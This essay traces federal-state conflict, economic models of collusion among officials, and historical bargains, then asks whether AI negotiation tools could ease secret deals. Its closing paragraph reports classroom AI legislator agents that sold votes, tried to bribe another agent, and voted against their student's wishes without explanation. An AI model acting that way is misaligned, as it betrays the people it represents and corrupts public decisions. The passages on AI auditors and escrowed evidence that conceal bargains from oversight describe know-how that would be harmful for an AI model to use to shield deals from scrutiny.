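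Edward Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2012) compares the American South with provinces in Argentina and Mexico to explain how such rulers survive for so long. A ruler is stronger than his opponents inside the province, so he tries to keep disputes local. His opponents need to make them national because their possible allies live elsewhere. The ruler therefore tries to monopolize the links between the province and the national capital. He also seeks influence in the capital, so that national leaders need his votes and have reason not to look closely at how he governs. In the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero, one family's rule collapsed in 2004 after the murder of two young women drew national attention and the federal government took over the province.

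Southern politicians were well connected in Washington. Their senators faced little competition at home, gained seniority, chaired important committees and used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate. Bills against lynching passed the House in 1922, 1937 and 1940 but died in the Senate. National Democratic leaders who wanted southern votes for other laws had reason to leave the South alone. The federal check on the southern states failed even though northerners could read about lynchings and some wanted to act. They lacked the votes, and the politicians who had them were getting something in return for staying silent.

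The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that the autonomy of American states had mainly benefited white southerners who wanted to oppress Black people, and concluded that anyone who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism. He also rejected the general claim that dividing power between levels of government protects freedom, because a local majority that controls a policy can impose it on a local minority, even if most people in the country agree with that minority. He took a milder view of federalism in later work, when he had become more worried about the size of the national government.

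The national government's record weakens Riker's charge for some periods. Congress wrote the Fugitive Slave Act, the Supreme Court approved segregation in 1896, and Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated federal offices. A single national legislature in 1900 might have spread southern rules to the North. Riker's argument fits the years from the 1940s to the 1960s much better, when national opinion was moving against segregation and southern states resisted. Federal intervention then had a large effect. In Mississippi, about 7 percent of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote in 1964. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and sent federal registrars into the state, and by 1967 about 60 percent were registered.

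In the 1950s and 1960s, Washington used the same tools that states resisted in 2025. Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard in 1957 against the wishes of Governor Orval Faubus, who had used it to keep Black children out of a high school in Little Rock. After 1964, federal officials threatened to withhold school money from districts that stayed segregated. A rule that presidents may never command the Guard without a governor's consent, or attach conditions to grants, would have protected Faubus as well as Newsom. The legal difference is that Congress had authorized the earlier actions. Eisenhower was enforcing a court order under the Insurrection Act, and the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in federally funded schools. In the Los Angeles case, the judges found no statute that fitted the facts, and in the grant cases, states complained of conditions that Congress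 had never enacted.

### Measuring democracy in the states

In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Jacob Grumbach tested whether states still shelter undemocratic rule. He built a State Democracy Index for 2000 to 2018 from 51 indicators covering partisan bias in district maps, rules on registration and voting, waiting times at polling places, post-election audits, and how closely state policy follows public opinion.

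Grumbach used a statistical model to estimate how much each indicator should count. He treated the indicators like exam questions and each state in each year like a student whose ability nobody can observe directly. In the model, a state's result on indicator *j* depends on βⱼθ − αⱼ plus random error, where θ is the state's underlying level of democracy that year, αⱼ is how hard the indicator is to satisfy, and βⱼ is how well it separates more democratic states from less democratic ones. He estimated these values by fitting the model to the data. An indicator unrelated to the others, such as the number of military ballots that voters failed to return, gets a β close to zero and barely affects the score. He also tried a plain average of all 51 indicators and got similar results.

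To look for causes, he compared the change in a state's score after one party took control with the change over the same years in states where control did not change. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states, such as their history. When Republicans held the whole state government, the score fell by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Closer competition between the parties went with a modest rise of 0.14 to 0.21, and the ideological distance between them made almost no difference. Growth in the nonwhite population explained little.

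North Carolina ranked among the most democratic states in 2000 and near the bottom by 2018. Republicans won its legislature in 2010 and redrew the districts. After winning the governorship in 2012, they passed a strict voter identification law and cut early voting. In 2018 they won about 50.3 percent of the two-party vote for Congress and 10 of the state's 13 seats. Wisconsin's ranking fell in much the same way, while those of Illinois and Vermont rose.

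The index has limits that bear on its main result. It covers a short period, in the middle of which Republicans had an unusual opportunity to draw maps in their favor, because they made large gains in 2010, just before every state had to redraw its districts. Democrats drew Illinois's congressional map to their own advantage after the same census, yet the state's score rose because other indicators outweighed the map. Some laws may also matter less in practice than on paper. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons found in 2021 that strict identification laws had no significant effect on turnout. This doubt applies less to gerrymandering, which accounts for much of Grumbach's result, because it changes who governs even if everybody votes. Grumbach acknowledges that the differences he measures are far smaller than those of the segregated South. The index now extends to 2023, according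 to *Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025).

Grumbach attributes the pattern to the groups that make up the national Republican Party. Similar incentives could move another party at another time, as they moved southern Democrats in 1900. In *Is Democracy Declining in the American States*, a discussion with Grossmann, he also describes his book's finding that parties copy successful policies only from states that their own party governs. That undercuts the old hope that states would act as laboratories for the whole country. The same people in a state party can fight a president of the other party and arrange never to lose at home. The rulings that keep a president out of state voter lists also leave North Carolina's legislature in charge of its elections.

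### The fight over state AI laws

If state officials mostly serve their party, Republicans in the states should yield when Republicans in Washington want a power that the states hold. A dispute over artificial intelligence tested this in 2025. In May the House passed a tax and spending bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and in June seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same.

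Senate Republicans tried to save the ban on state AI regulation by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove it. The letters from Republican governors are better evidence of opposition because they came while the outcome was in doubt. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, and Congress left it out.

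Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, told officials to deny some broadband money to states whose laws they considered burdensome, and asked advisers to draft a bill that would override such laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said an executive order cannot displace state legislation. But Republicans resisted less where the White House could press them in private. In February 2026 it told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a Republican's bill to make AI developers publish safety plans, and the bill died.

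The governors and attorneys general defended their office against their own party, which they had mostly failed to do over withheld grants and voter lists. This was easier partly because the ban would have stripped every state of a power at once, the kind of general encroachment Madison described. Voters in both parties also liked laws that protect children and artists, and many states had already passed some. Trump had not yet made the issue a test of loyalty when the first letters went out, and signing a letter with 39 colleagues is much safer than suing the president. A stronger test would come if the federal government sued a Republican state over its AI law, or withheld its broadband money, and the state's attorney general fought it in court.

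States that keep their authority over AI can use it well, badly or not at all, so a victory for state office-holders does not necessarily protect the public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that weak safeguards had let people use its models for cyberattacks. According to Miller, Illinois's attorney general showed interest in investigating technology companies but declined to discuss any plans. A ban would have removed some of the legal means for such cases without replacing them, since it contained no federal rules for the companies to follow.

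### When federal-state conflict protects people

People benefit from a state's fight with Washington when state officials have a reason to care about them. That reason may be votes, money the state itself would lose, or hostility to the president's party. Fugitives in Massachusetts couldn't vote, but they had active sympathizers who could. Black citizens in Mississippi before 1965 had no vote and few allies in state office, so they needed a federal government strong enough to override the state. Voters in the 18 states that surrendered their lists could vote, but their officials sided with the president, so they had to rely on a private lawsuit. In these cases, people were safest when they could appeal to more than one government or court, and most exposed when state and federal officials agreed.

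This also suggests that judges settling such disputes should treat a state's claim as strong when the state insists that the president obey conditions Congress wrote, and as weak when it uses its autonomy to keep residents from voting or reaching a federal court. Those restrictions weaken the elections that are supposed to restrain state officials and stop residents from seeking outside help.

Success rates in court cannot show how much protection people got, because they leave out every state that did not sue. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing grant payments in states that won orders with payments in similar states that did not sue. They could also compare how many citizens lost their voter registration in the 18 cooperating states and in those that refused. Such comparisons would need care, since states that cooperate may already remove voters more aggressively.

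Changes of office-holder offer a cleaner test of whether party or office drives these suits. Thirty-one races for attorney general were on the ballot in 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *The 31 races that could shift the legal fight against Trump*), and Democrats gained five of the offices. Those five states will have the same residents, budgets and federal grants in January 2027 as they had in December. If the new attorneys general join suits that their predecessors ignored, and payments or protections improve only in their states, party rivalry will have determined who was protected. If some of the remaining Republican attorneys general also sue to recover their states' money, office and state interest will have mattered more than the record so far suggests.

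One way to test whether states shelter abuses is to compare states that lose federal supervision with states that never had it. The Supreme Court made this comparison possible in 2013, when Shelby County v. Holder freed mostly southern states and counties from needing federal approval to change their voting rules. If the turnout gap between white and Black citizens has since grown faster there than in similar places that never needed approval, federal supervision was protecting people whom their own state governments would not protect.

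## What keeps rival office-holders from a bargain at the public's expense?

In the states' record, people were most vulnerable to abuse when state and federal officials agreed. Rival officials often have something to trade, so why don't they agree more often? The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that two parties who can negotiate without cost, and can rely on the terms, will find any deal that leaves both better off. On that reasoning, a president and a committee chair would reach a deal whenever an abuse is worth more to him than exposing it is worth to her. The people harmed by the abuse take no part in the negotiation, so a deal that benefits both officials can still do more harm than good.

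Nobody can count the secret deals that succeeded, but many profitable ones plainly never happen. Economists attribute this to bargaining costs, including the difficulty of paying a rival secretly and the risk of trusting him afterward. *The Federalist 10* and *55* assumed that these costs were high. Economists' models show what keeps them high and what happens when they fall.

### Two bodies that must agree

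*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) presents the best-known model of separated powers. It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which settles who decides but cannot list what officials must do in every situation. Officials can use that freedom to enrich themselves, and the threat of being voted out at the next election only partly restrains them.

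The following numerical example is not in the paper. Suppose that taxes can raise at most 100, that one official controls both taxes and spending, and that re-election is worth 40 to him. He can take all 100 and lose office, or take less and be re-elected. If voters demand 50 in public services, he can keep 50 and be re-elected, for a total of 90, so he prefers to take the 100. If they demand only 40, he keeps 60, and his total of 100 matches what he could steal. Voters must therefore let him keep 60, because under a stricter rule he would take everything.

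When the job is divided, an executive proposes how much to raise, and a legislature accepts or refuses that total and then decides how to spend it. Re-election is worth 40 to each. Voters re-elect the executive if taxes are no higher than 40, and the legislature if it delivers 40 in services. With only 40 to spend, the legislature gains nothing by stealing the money and losing office. The executive could propose 100, but would lose office and gain nothing, because the legislature would control the extra 60. The public now pays 40 and gets 40 in services.

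In the conflict of interest that Persson and colleagues describe, policy needs the consent of both bodies, but only the body that cannot take the money for itself sets the total. They add that this conflict can reveal information that voters lack. An executive who gains nothing from a bigger budget has no reason to confirm a false claim that services have become more expensive.

The two officials could do better by colluding. If they raise 100, split it evenly and both lose office, each ends up with 50 instead of 40. To remove that incentive, voters would have to let the pair keep 20 on top of their offices, which are worth 80 together. But dividing a job between two officials may also divide its value. If each office is worth only 20, voters would have to concede 60, as much as the lone official kept.

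| | Taxes | Services | Officials keep | Citizens keep untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Two officials who cannot make a deal | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Two who can, each office worth 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Two who can, each office worth 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The example takes the value of re-election as given. *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (Acemoglu 2017) works through, for students, a later version by the same economists in which an office is worth only what its holder expects to take in future terms. Voters then have to let politicians keep some public money so that they fear losing office, much as an employer pays a good wage so that workers fear losing their jobs. Three legislators represent three equal districts with a total income of 3, and each values a gain in the next term at a fraction δ of the same gain now. If one legislator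 proposes the whole budget and needs one other vote, politicians keep 3(1 − δ)/(1 − δ/3). If one proposes the tax and another proposes the spending, they keep 3(1 − δ)/(1 + 2δ/3).

With δ at 0.4 and total income scaled to 100, the amount politicians keep falls from 69 to 47 and taxes fall from 100 to 68. Spending on the public also falls, from 31 to 21, because politicians who expect to take less later have less reason to restrain themselves now. Citizens are still better off, because they keep 32 in untaxed income.

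The version also includes a parliamentary government, in which two legislators govern as partners and decide taxes and spending together. Taxes return to 100 and politicians again keep 69, so an alliance between the two deciders can undo all that separation gained for taxpayers. However, public goods improve because the partners take account of two districts instead of one. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) describe the same trade-off, with less waste under separated powers and a more equal distribution under a cohesive legislature. In data from around 1990, countries with presidential systems had smaller governments than parliamentary ones after adjusting for economic and social differences. This fits the model, although small governments aren't necessarily honest.

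Persson, Roland and Tabellini argue in a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, that dividing power is not enough to protect the public. If each body can draw on the budget without the other's consent, each takes more because the other may take whatever it leaves. This common-pool problem can leave voters worse off than they would be under one official. The rules for choosing officials must also prevent the two bodies from colluding. For a similar reason, Madison wanted each department to have little say in choosing the members of the others. Political parties complicate both arguments because they tie officials together regardless of who formally appointed them.

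### Promises that nobody can enforce

The arithmetic in the example leaves out the order in which the colluding officials act. The executive has to act first, by proposing taxes of 100. Once the money has arrived, the legislature can keep all of it. It has promised him half, but it will lose office whether or not it pays, and no court will enforce the promise. An executive who foresees this will not propose the 100. The deal fails, even though both would profit from it, because the legislature cannot bind itself to pay.

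Daron Acemoglu generalized this commitment problem in a 2003 article, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* He argues that the state enforces contracts between private parties, but nobody stands above the state to enforce its own promises. This keeps rulers and citizens from doing what Coase's reasoning would predict, which is to agree on the policies that produce the most wealth and then divide it. Suppose a dictator blocks a reform because it would weaken his hold on power, even though it would make the country richer. The citizens could offer him a pension to step aside, but after he has gone, they have no reason to pay it. If he stays and promises to govern better in return for money, he can take the money and break the promise. Both sides see this, so they make no deal and the country stays poor.

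Acemoglu used the commitment problem to explain why governments persist with bad policies, and did not present it as a safeguard. It protects the public only when the deal it blocks would have been at the public's expense. It also blocks good bargains, such as one in which a president accepts limits on his power in return for money he needs now.

Officials can keep a bargain from breaking down in several ways. They can exchange favors at the same moment, write the deal into a law that is hard to repeal, or give each other evidence that would ruin them both. They can also trade repeatedly in small amounts, so that each fears losing the next trade. Suppose two officials each gain 10 a year from ignoring the other's misconduct, and either could gain 25 once by exposing it, which would end the arrangement. If the arrangement has a 50 percent chance of continuing each year, silence is worth a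 total of about 20, so exposing the other is worth more. If the chance is 90 percent, silence is worth about 100. Silent bargains are therefore less stable when turnover in office is high and more stable when seats are safe.

### Paying off the person who watches

One official often supervises another and reports to someone else, as an auditor does for Congress or a committee does for voters. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analyzed what happens when the supervisor and the person supervised collude. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to find out whether a worker's task was hard or easy. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can hide but cannot invent. If the task was easy, the worker will pay him to say he found nothing, so that poor results look like bad luck.

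The owner can keep a supervisor from hiding what he finds about a worker by paying him at least as much for proof as the worker would pay him to hide it. In government, an agency might have to return 30 if its auditor reported what he had found. It can't pay him openly, so it arranges a favor, such as a job after he retires. If a third of the value is lost along the way, the favor is worth 20 to him, and the public can keep him honest with a reward just above 20. If only a tenth is lost, the reward must exceed 27. The loss on secret payments thus lowers the reward the public has to offer. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces such losses to the supervisor's dislike of risk, which makes an uncertain bribe worth less to him than its face value, and finds that they change with the size of the stakes.

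The owner can also give the worker less to hide by tying less of his pay to results, but the worker then has less reason to try. Tirole concluded that alliances can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organization. Rewarding the supervisor for proof also works badly if he can forge it. Tirole's model assumes he cannot, but partisan investigators can forge evidence.

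*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who lies about what he found from one who takes payment not to look. It shows that the owner can ignore the second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A committee chair who agrees not to investigate an agency is colluding in this second way. Her bargain is harder to expose because there is no buried report to leak, and because it can look exactly like a lack of interest.

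Someone outside the pair can upset such deals. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, considered a regulator who may side with the industry he regulates but must hold a hearing where advocacy groups can argue against his proposal. How well this works depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs. If the people who pay are scattered or poorly informed, there may be no one at the hearing to speak for them.

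### Why two regulators can cost more to corrupt than one

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that splitting a supervisor's job between regulators can help limit collusion even if none of them can be trusted. Each regulator knows only part of the truth and so has less room to exploit it.

Dividing oversight between regulators can reduce the reward needed to keep them from taking bribes. Suppose a company has hidden two facts from the public. Concealing one is worth 10 to the company, and concealing both is worth 30. A single regulator who discovers both can demand up to 30 for silence, so the public must offer him a reward of 30 to report. Suppose instead that each fact goes to a different regulator, and neither knows whether the other has found anything. One regulator's silence is then worth 20 to the company if the other fact stays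 hidden and 10 if it comes out. A regulator who wants to be certain that the company will accept his demand can ask for only 10, so rewards of 10 each, or 20 in all, are enough.

Laffont and Martimort's result holds only when regulators make offers that the company is certain to accept, whatever its circumstances. Under that condition, they report, the result survives changes in the company's preferences and in the order of events. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might demand 20. The result also fails if the two regulators share what they know, because they then act as a single regulator. Inspectors who exchange findings to catch more fraud may therefore also become easier to bribe as a group.

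Dividing power can also make government's promises more reliable. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, explains the existence of several regulators by government's limited ability to commit itself. A government that can easily reopen its contracts will be tempted to, and a second regulator makes this harder, though it reduces efficiency. But durable commitments can also protect a bad bargain. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that independent judges help interest groups by enforcing the deals of earlier legislatures, even after the current legislature has lost interest in them. Separation of powers makes many collusive deals hard to reach, but it also makes those that become law hard to undo.

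### The settlement of 1877

A notorious American bargain between rivals followed the presidential election of 1876. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, had 184 electoral votes and needed 185. Both parties claimed the remaining 20, of which 19 came from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina, the last southern states with Republican governments. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, so neither party could settle the count alone. Congress created a commission of senators, representatives and Supreme Court justices. The commission voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to give every disputed vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. Some House Democrats then tried to delay the count past the end of the presidential term.

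In late February 1877 allies of Hayes met southern Democrats at Wormley's Hotel in Washington and assured them that he would not use troops to keep the Republican governments of Louisiana and South Carolina in power. The Democrats' effort to delay the electoral count collapsed, and Congress declared Hayes the winner on March 2. In April he ordered the soldiers guarding the two statehouses back to their barracks, and both governments fell. The new Democratic governors promised to respect the rights of Black citizens.

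The historian C. Vann Woodward argued in *Reunion and Reaction* (1951) that the hotel meeting was of minor importance. In his account, newspapermen and railroad lobbyists had spent months arranging a larger deal. Southern Democrats would get a cabinet post and federal money for a railroad to the Pacific, and in return they would help Republicans elect the Speaker of the House. Allan Peskin replied in 1973 that most of these terms were never carried out. Hayes did appoint a southern Democrat as postmaster general, but the railroad got no subsidy and Democrats kept the speakership. Michael Les Benedict also rejected much of Woodward's account in 1980.

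There is further reason to doubt that one deal ended Reconstruction, the attempt to rebuild the South with equal rights. Before Hayes took office, Ulysses Grant had already told Louisiana's Republican governor that he would no longer use troops to support him. House Democrats were refusing to fund the army unless it stopped protecting such governments. Hayes may therefore have bargained away protection that he could not have continued for long. He also still defended the federal laws protecting voters, and in 1879 he vetoed a series of spending bills to which Democrats had attached repeals of those laws.

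Whichever account is right, the terms people kept and the terms they broke fit the commitment problem well. Hayes could withdraw soldiers with a single order, and everyone could see whether he had done it. A railroad subsidy needed hundreds of later votes from people who had promised nothing. The governors' promise to protect Black citizens was the least secure, because the soldiers who might have enforced it had just left.

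Go-betweens had made it easier to find a deal and to trust the other side with private information. They could carry an offer that no party leader wanted to make in person and could deny it later. The deadline also helped, since a new term had to begin in March. The settlement came at the expense of Black southerners, whom no one at the hotel represented.

Party rivalry nearly reopened the matter in 1890, when House Republicans passed a bill for federal supervision of elections. Senators postponed it that summer to pass a tariff, and the next January a few Republicans from silver-mining states joined Democrats to set it aside, in another trade at the expense of the same people. The arrangement ended only with the civil rights laws of the 1960s, after Black migration to northern cities had given politicians there their own reason to attack it.

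### Safe seats in California

The district maps that California's two parties agreed on in 2001 come closer to the economists' model, because the negotiators openly protected their own jobs. In *Gerrymandering and Political Cartels* (2002), the law professor Samuel Issacharoff compared such maps to a cartel. Two companies that divide a territory and stay out of each other's half break antitrust law, even if each treats its customers well, because customers can no longer punish either company by switching. Two parties that give each other safe seats likewise keep voters from punishing either party by switching. Issacharoff proposed that courts distrust any map drawn by people with a stake in it, instead of trying to measure how unfair each map is.

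Nathaniel Persily, also a law professor, defended leaving the task to politicians. He argued that any method of drawing districts has political effects, and that a bipartisan map at least reflects a compromise between elected politicians. It can also give each party about its fair share of seats, an aim the Supreme Court had accepted in 1973 when it upheld a Connecticut plan. These are fair points against the idea that a neutral map exists, but they do less to justify a map that removes nearly all risk for the people who approve it. Under California's bipartisan map, used from 2002 to 2010, only one of the state's 53 congressional seats changed party.

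Democrats, who controlled the state government, could have tried to take more seats from Republicans. But a one-sided map would have risked a referendum or a lawsuit, and might have made some of their own incumbents less safe. Most Democratic members of Congress paid $20,000 each to the consultant who drew the congressional districts. One of them, Loretta Sanchez, pointed out that this was cheap next to the cost of a competitive campaign.

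Software had made this deal easier to find. A mapmaker with voting records for every neighborhood could show each incumbent how safe a proposed district would be, and both parties could check the figures. The agreement needed almost no enforcement, because once the maps became law neither side could break it for ten years. This solved the problem that the executive and legislature could not solve in the numerical example.

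Voters lost most of their power to replace a representative with someone from the other party. Latino voters in southern California also complained that the mapmakers had divided their communities to protect sitting Democrats, but a federal court rejected their suit in 2002. In 2008 voters created a citizens' redistricting commission, and in 2010 they put it in charge of congressional districts as well. They could do this because California's constitution lets them pass laws and amendments without their representatives. Party returned to the maps in November 2025, when, after Texas Republicans redrew their state's districts, Californians approved a temporary congressional map that the Democratic legislature had designed to win seats. Like the earlier bargain, this open party rivalry made districts less competitive, but with the voters' consent.

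### The tobacco settlement

State attorneys general sued cigarette makers in the 1990s to recover what the states had spent treating smokers. The two sides announced a national agreement in 1997, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. That November, 46 states reached their own $206 billion settlement with the largest companies, through which attorneys general learned to act together. The companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack as soon as the states signed.

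Michael Greve, a legal scholar who favors competition between states, considers the settlement a cartel. The companies' payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, so they work like a tax on smokers, though no legislature voted for them as a tax. Higher prices would normally let new companies undercut the old ones. The settlement therefore encouraged each state to pass a model law that makes companies outside the agreement put money into escrow for each cigarette they sell. A state that failed to enforce such a law could lose much of its settlement income, so the states had a financial reason to protect the companies they had sued.

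The Constitution forbids states to make compacts with one another without the consent of Congress, and Greve argued in 2003 that this clause exists to stop such arrangements. Congress never approved the settlement, but federal courts upheld it because they found that the states had gained no power at the national government's expense. Greve thinks this is the wrong test, since a pact among states can harm consumers and the residents of other states.

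*The Upside-Down Constitution* (2012) argues that states often prefer to collude through Washington. States that compete for residents and businesses must keep taxes low and services good, and a federal rule that binds all of them spares their officials that pressure. Florida banned inheritance taxes in 1924, hoping to attract rich retirees. Congress had taxed estates since 1916, and in 1926 it let state death taxes offset up to 80 percent of the federal tax. Florida's heirs then owed Washington about as much as heirs elsewhere owed Washington and their states combined, so Florida lost its advantage. On this account, the national government can enforce a bargain that the states could not keep on their own, as well as check them.

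Congress also helped the states keep the tobacco money. Many of their claims were based on the cost of Medicaid, the health program for the poor. The federal government had paid more than half of that cost and could have asked for a share of the money, but in 1999 Congress gave up the federal claim after the states lobbied against it.

The settlement had lowered nearly every obstacle to a bargain. Lawyers working for a share of the proceeds had prepared the cases for many states at once, a small group of attorneys general negotiated for the rest, and the payment formula enforced the deal. Smokers, who are poorer than average, paid most of the bill, and small manufacturers paid some of it. But higher prices also led some people to smoke less or never start, a benefit the cartel comparison leaves out. Even so, the states came to depend on the industry. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip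 Morris to pay about $7.1 billion to smokers and $3 billion to the state, and to post a huge bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its payment to the states, and attorneys general from more than 30 of them asked the court to reduce the bond. In Tirole's terms, the supervisors now shared the interests of the company they supervised.

Nothing has ended the tobacco settlement. The courts have refused to, and neither political party wants the payments to stop. The payments shrink as people quit smoking, and for a few years smaller companies took sales from the ones that had signed, until states tightened their escrow laws. Voters in California could overrule both parties by initiative, but smokers in the 46 settling states can't vote together on a single initiative.

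## Would AI negotiation make such bargains easier?

Rival officials have sometimes had outside help in making bargains. Mapping software showed California's incumbents which districts would be safe, and lawyers who worked for many states at once prepared the tobacco cases. Artificial intelligence could give any two officials similar help for very little money. In AI-mediated bargaining, AI systems search for deals, represent the parties, keep their information confidential or monitor whether they comply.

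Economists have reason to expect AI negotiation to make such bargains much easier. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets explains much of how people organize business. That cost comes from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and AI agents could one day do all four for almost nothing. The chapter is about consumers and companies, but a president and a committee chair who want to trade favors face the same tasks.

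### What AI could do to each cost

The most detailed designs come from the research group Forethought, whose *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools that could help people reach agreements and keep them.

An official who wants to trade must first guess what a rival wants, because asking can be dangerous. A senator who would drop an inquiry in return for a shipyard contract in her state cannot safely propose this, because the other side could publish the offer. In one of Forethought's designs, a register stores what people want and what they can offer, and discloses only enough for two of them to tell whether a deal is worth exploring. If such a register revealed the senator's offer only to someone who had already asked for it, she could make it with much less risk. That would weaken Madison's hope that distrust would keep plotters from talking. Shahidi and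 colleagues describe an innocent use of similar concealment, in which a job applicant's agent asks an employer every permitted question, including one about maternity leave, so that the question reveals nothing about her.

Once two parties are in contact, each could explain its aims to an AI delegate. The delegates would talk through a neutral mediator, which would hear private information from both sides and, without disclosing it, search for terms that both would like. Agents also have no reason to hurry, so they can keep many negotiations open for months, while human negotiators tire and settle.

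Even a perfect mediator would miss some deals, because the parties can lie to it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade between two people with private valuations unless an outsider adds money. Suppose a waiver is worth between 0 and 100 to a governor and would cost the administration between 0 and 100 to grant, with every amount equally likely and each side knowing only its own figure. A deal would be worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible rules, the two sides make a deal only when the governor's value exceeds the administration's cost by at least 25, which happens about 28 percent of the time. These rules still capture 84 percent of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the less valuable ones.

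Of the work involved in striking a bargain, AI already reduces drafting the most. An AI system can turn a conversation into precise terms and point out unenforceable clauses. Forethought also imagines a tool that reads a constitution or a set of rules and predicts how people will exploit them. Reformers could use it to close loopholes, but two officials could also use it to find a way to carry out their bargain without a vote, such as a waiver, a delayed payment or a hearing that the chair never schedules.

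To monitor a bargain, both parties would hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor would read one side's confidential records and report to both sides its conclusions and whether the records seemed complete. Its operator would then delete the data. A company could use such an auditor to prove to an investor that it is solvent without opening its accounts. An agency could use one to prove to a governor that it was quietly approving his state's requests. A later inquiry would find little to subpoena except the report, whereas Richard Nixon had kept the tapes that ended his presidency.

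Disputes are the hardest obstacle to remove from bargains between officials. Forethought proposes AI arbitrators that weigh the evidence and release money from an escrow account to the winner, but it accepts that this works only if courts recognize the ruling or the contract enforces itself. No court would enforce a senator's promise to drop an inquiry, and her vote can't be held in escrow. The arbitrator could instead hold in escrow evidence that would ruin her, and publish it if she broke her promise. That would solve the commitment problem, at least for officials willing to give an AI such evidence.

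Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices and help a small group plan a coup. A tool for finding weak points in rules would also help with a coup if few people had access to it. Forethought still favors building some versions of these tools, partly because it expects others to build them anyway with less care. It also thinks that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than exists today, and that confidential monitoring is among the hardest of its designs to achieve. The tools most needed for a dangerous secret pact are therefore probably further away than those that help a committee write an agenda.

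### What happened when AI systems bargained

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write contracts that they then keep. In their game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a small board of colored squares. A player gives up a chip of the matching color to enter a square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they often need each other's chips. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over.

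In the basic version, players could promise to pay for a partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promises. Players failed to pay 32 percent of the time on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about 1 percent of the time, and a small Qwen model failed 94 percent of the time.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the most successful version, a separate model turned the agreement into a short program that moved the chips automatically, and a player who could not hand over the chips it owed scored zero. The players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract.

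Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, and both players finished only 46 percent of the time. A judge model reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. The contracts usually covered too few squares for both players to finish, but players assumed they were enough and stopped making the extra trades they needed. People who rely on an AI-written agreement could make the same mistake.

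Officials cannot simply copy the successful version, because the game enforced deals by taking a player's chips even if the player no longer wanted to give them, and no program can force a legislator to hold a hearing. The test also used six models from 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Most of them played each board only once, and each played only against itself. The most important limit for the question of collusion is that the game had no third player whom a deal could hurt.

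*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, several language models and a set of purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive offers, though their partners often refused those offers. People trading among themselves gained about as much as language models trading among themselves, and the language models traded more cautiously. This result does not support the idea that a general-purpose model already finds many deals that people miss, at least in a simple game with clear values.

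Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a marketplace where AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of its employees. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. They found their own matches and haggled in ordinary language without a set procedure. But the average deal was worth about $22, and nobody had much reason to cheat.

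The closest thing to a political test comes from a class taught by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's business school, in which thirty students watched AI legislators negotiate and vote. Hall runs Free Systems, a research group that studies whether AI could help people govern themselves, according to Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes one student's agent that collected tokens by selling its vote on every proposal, another that tried to bribe a fellow agent, and a third that voted against its student's preferences on every issue and would not explain why.

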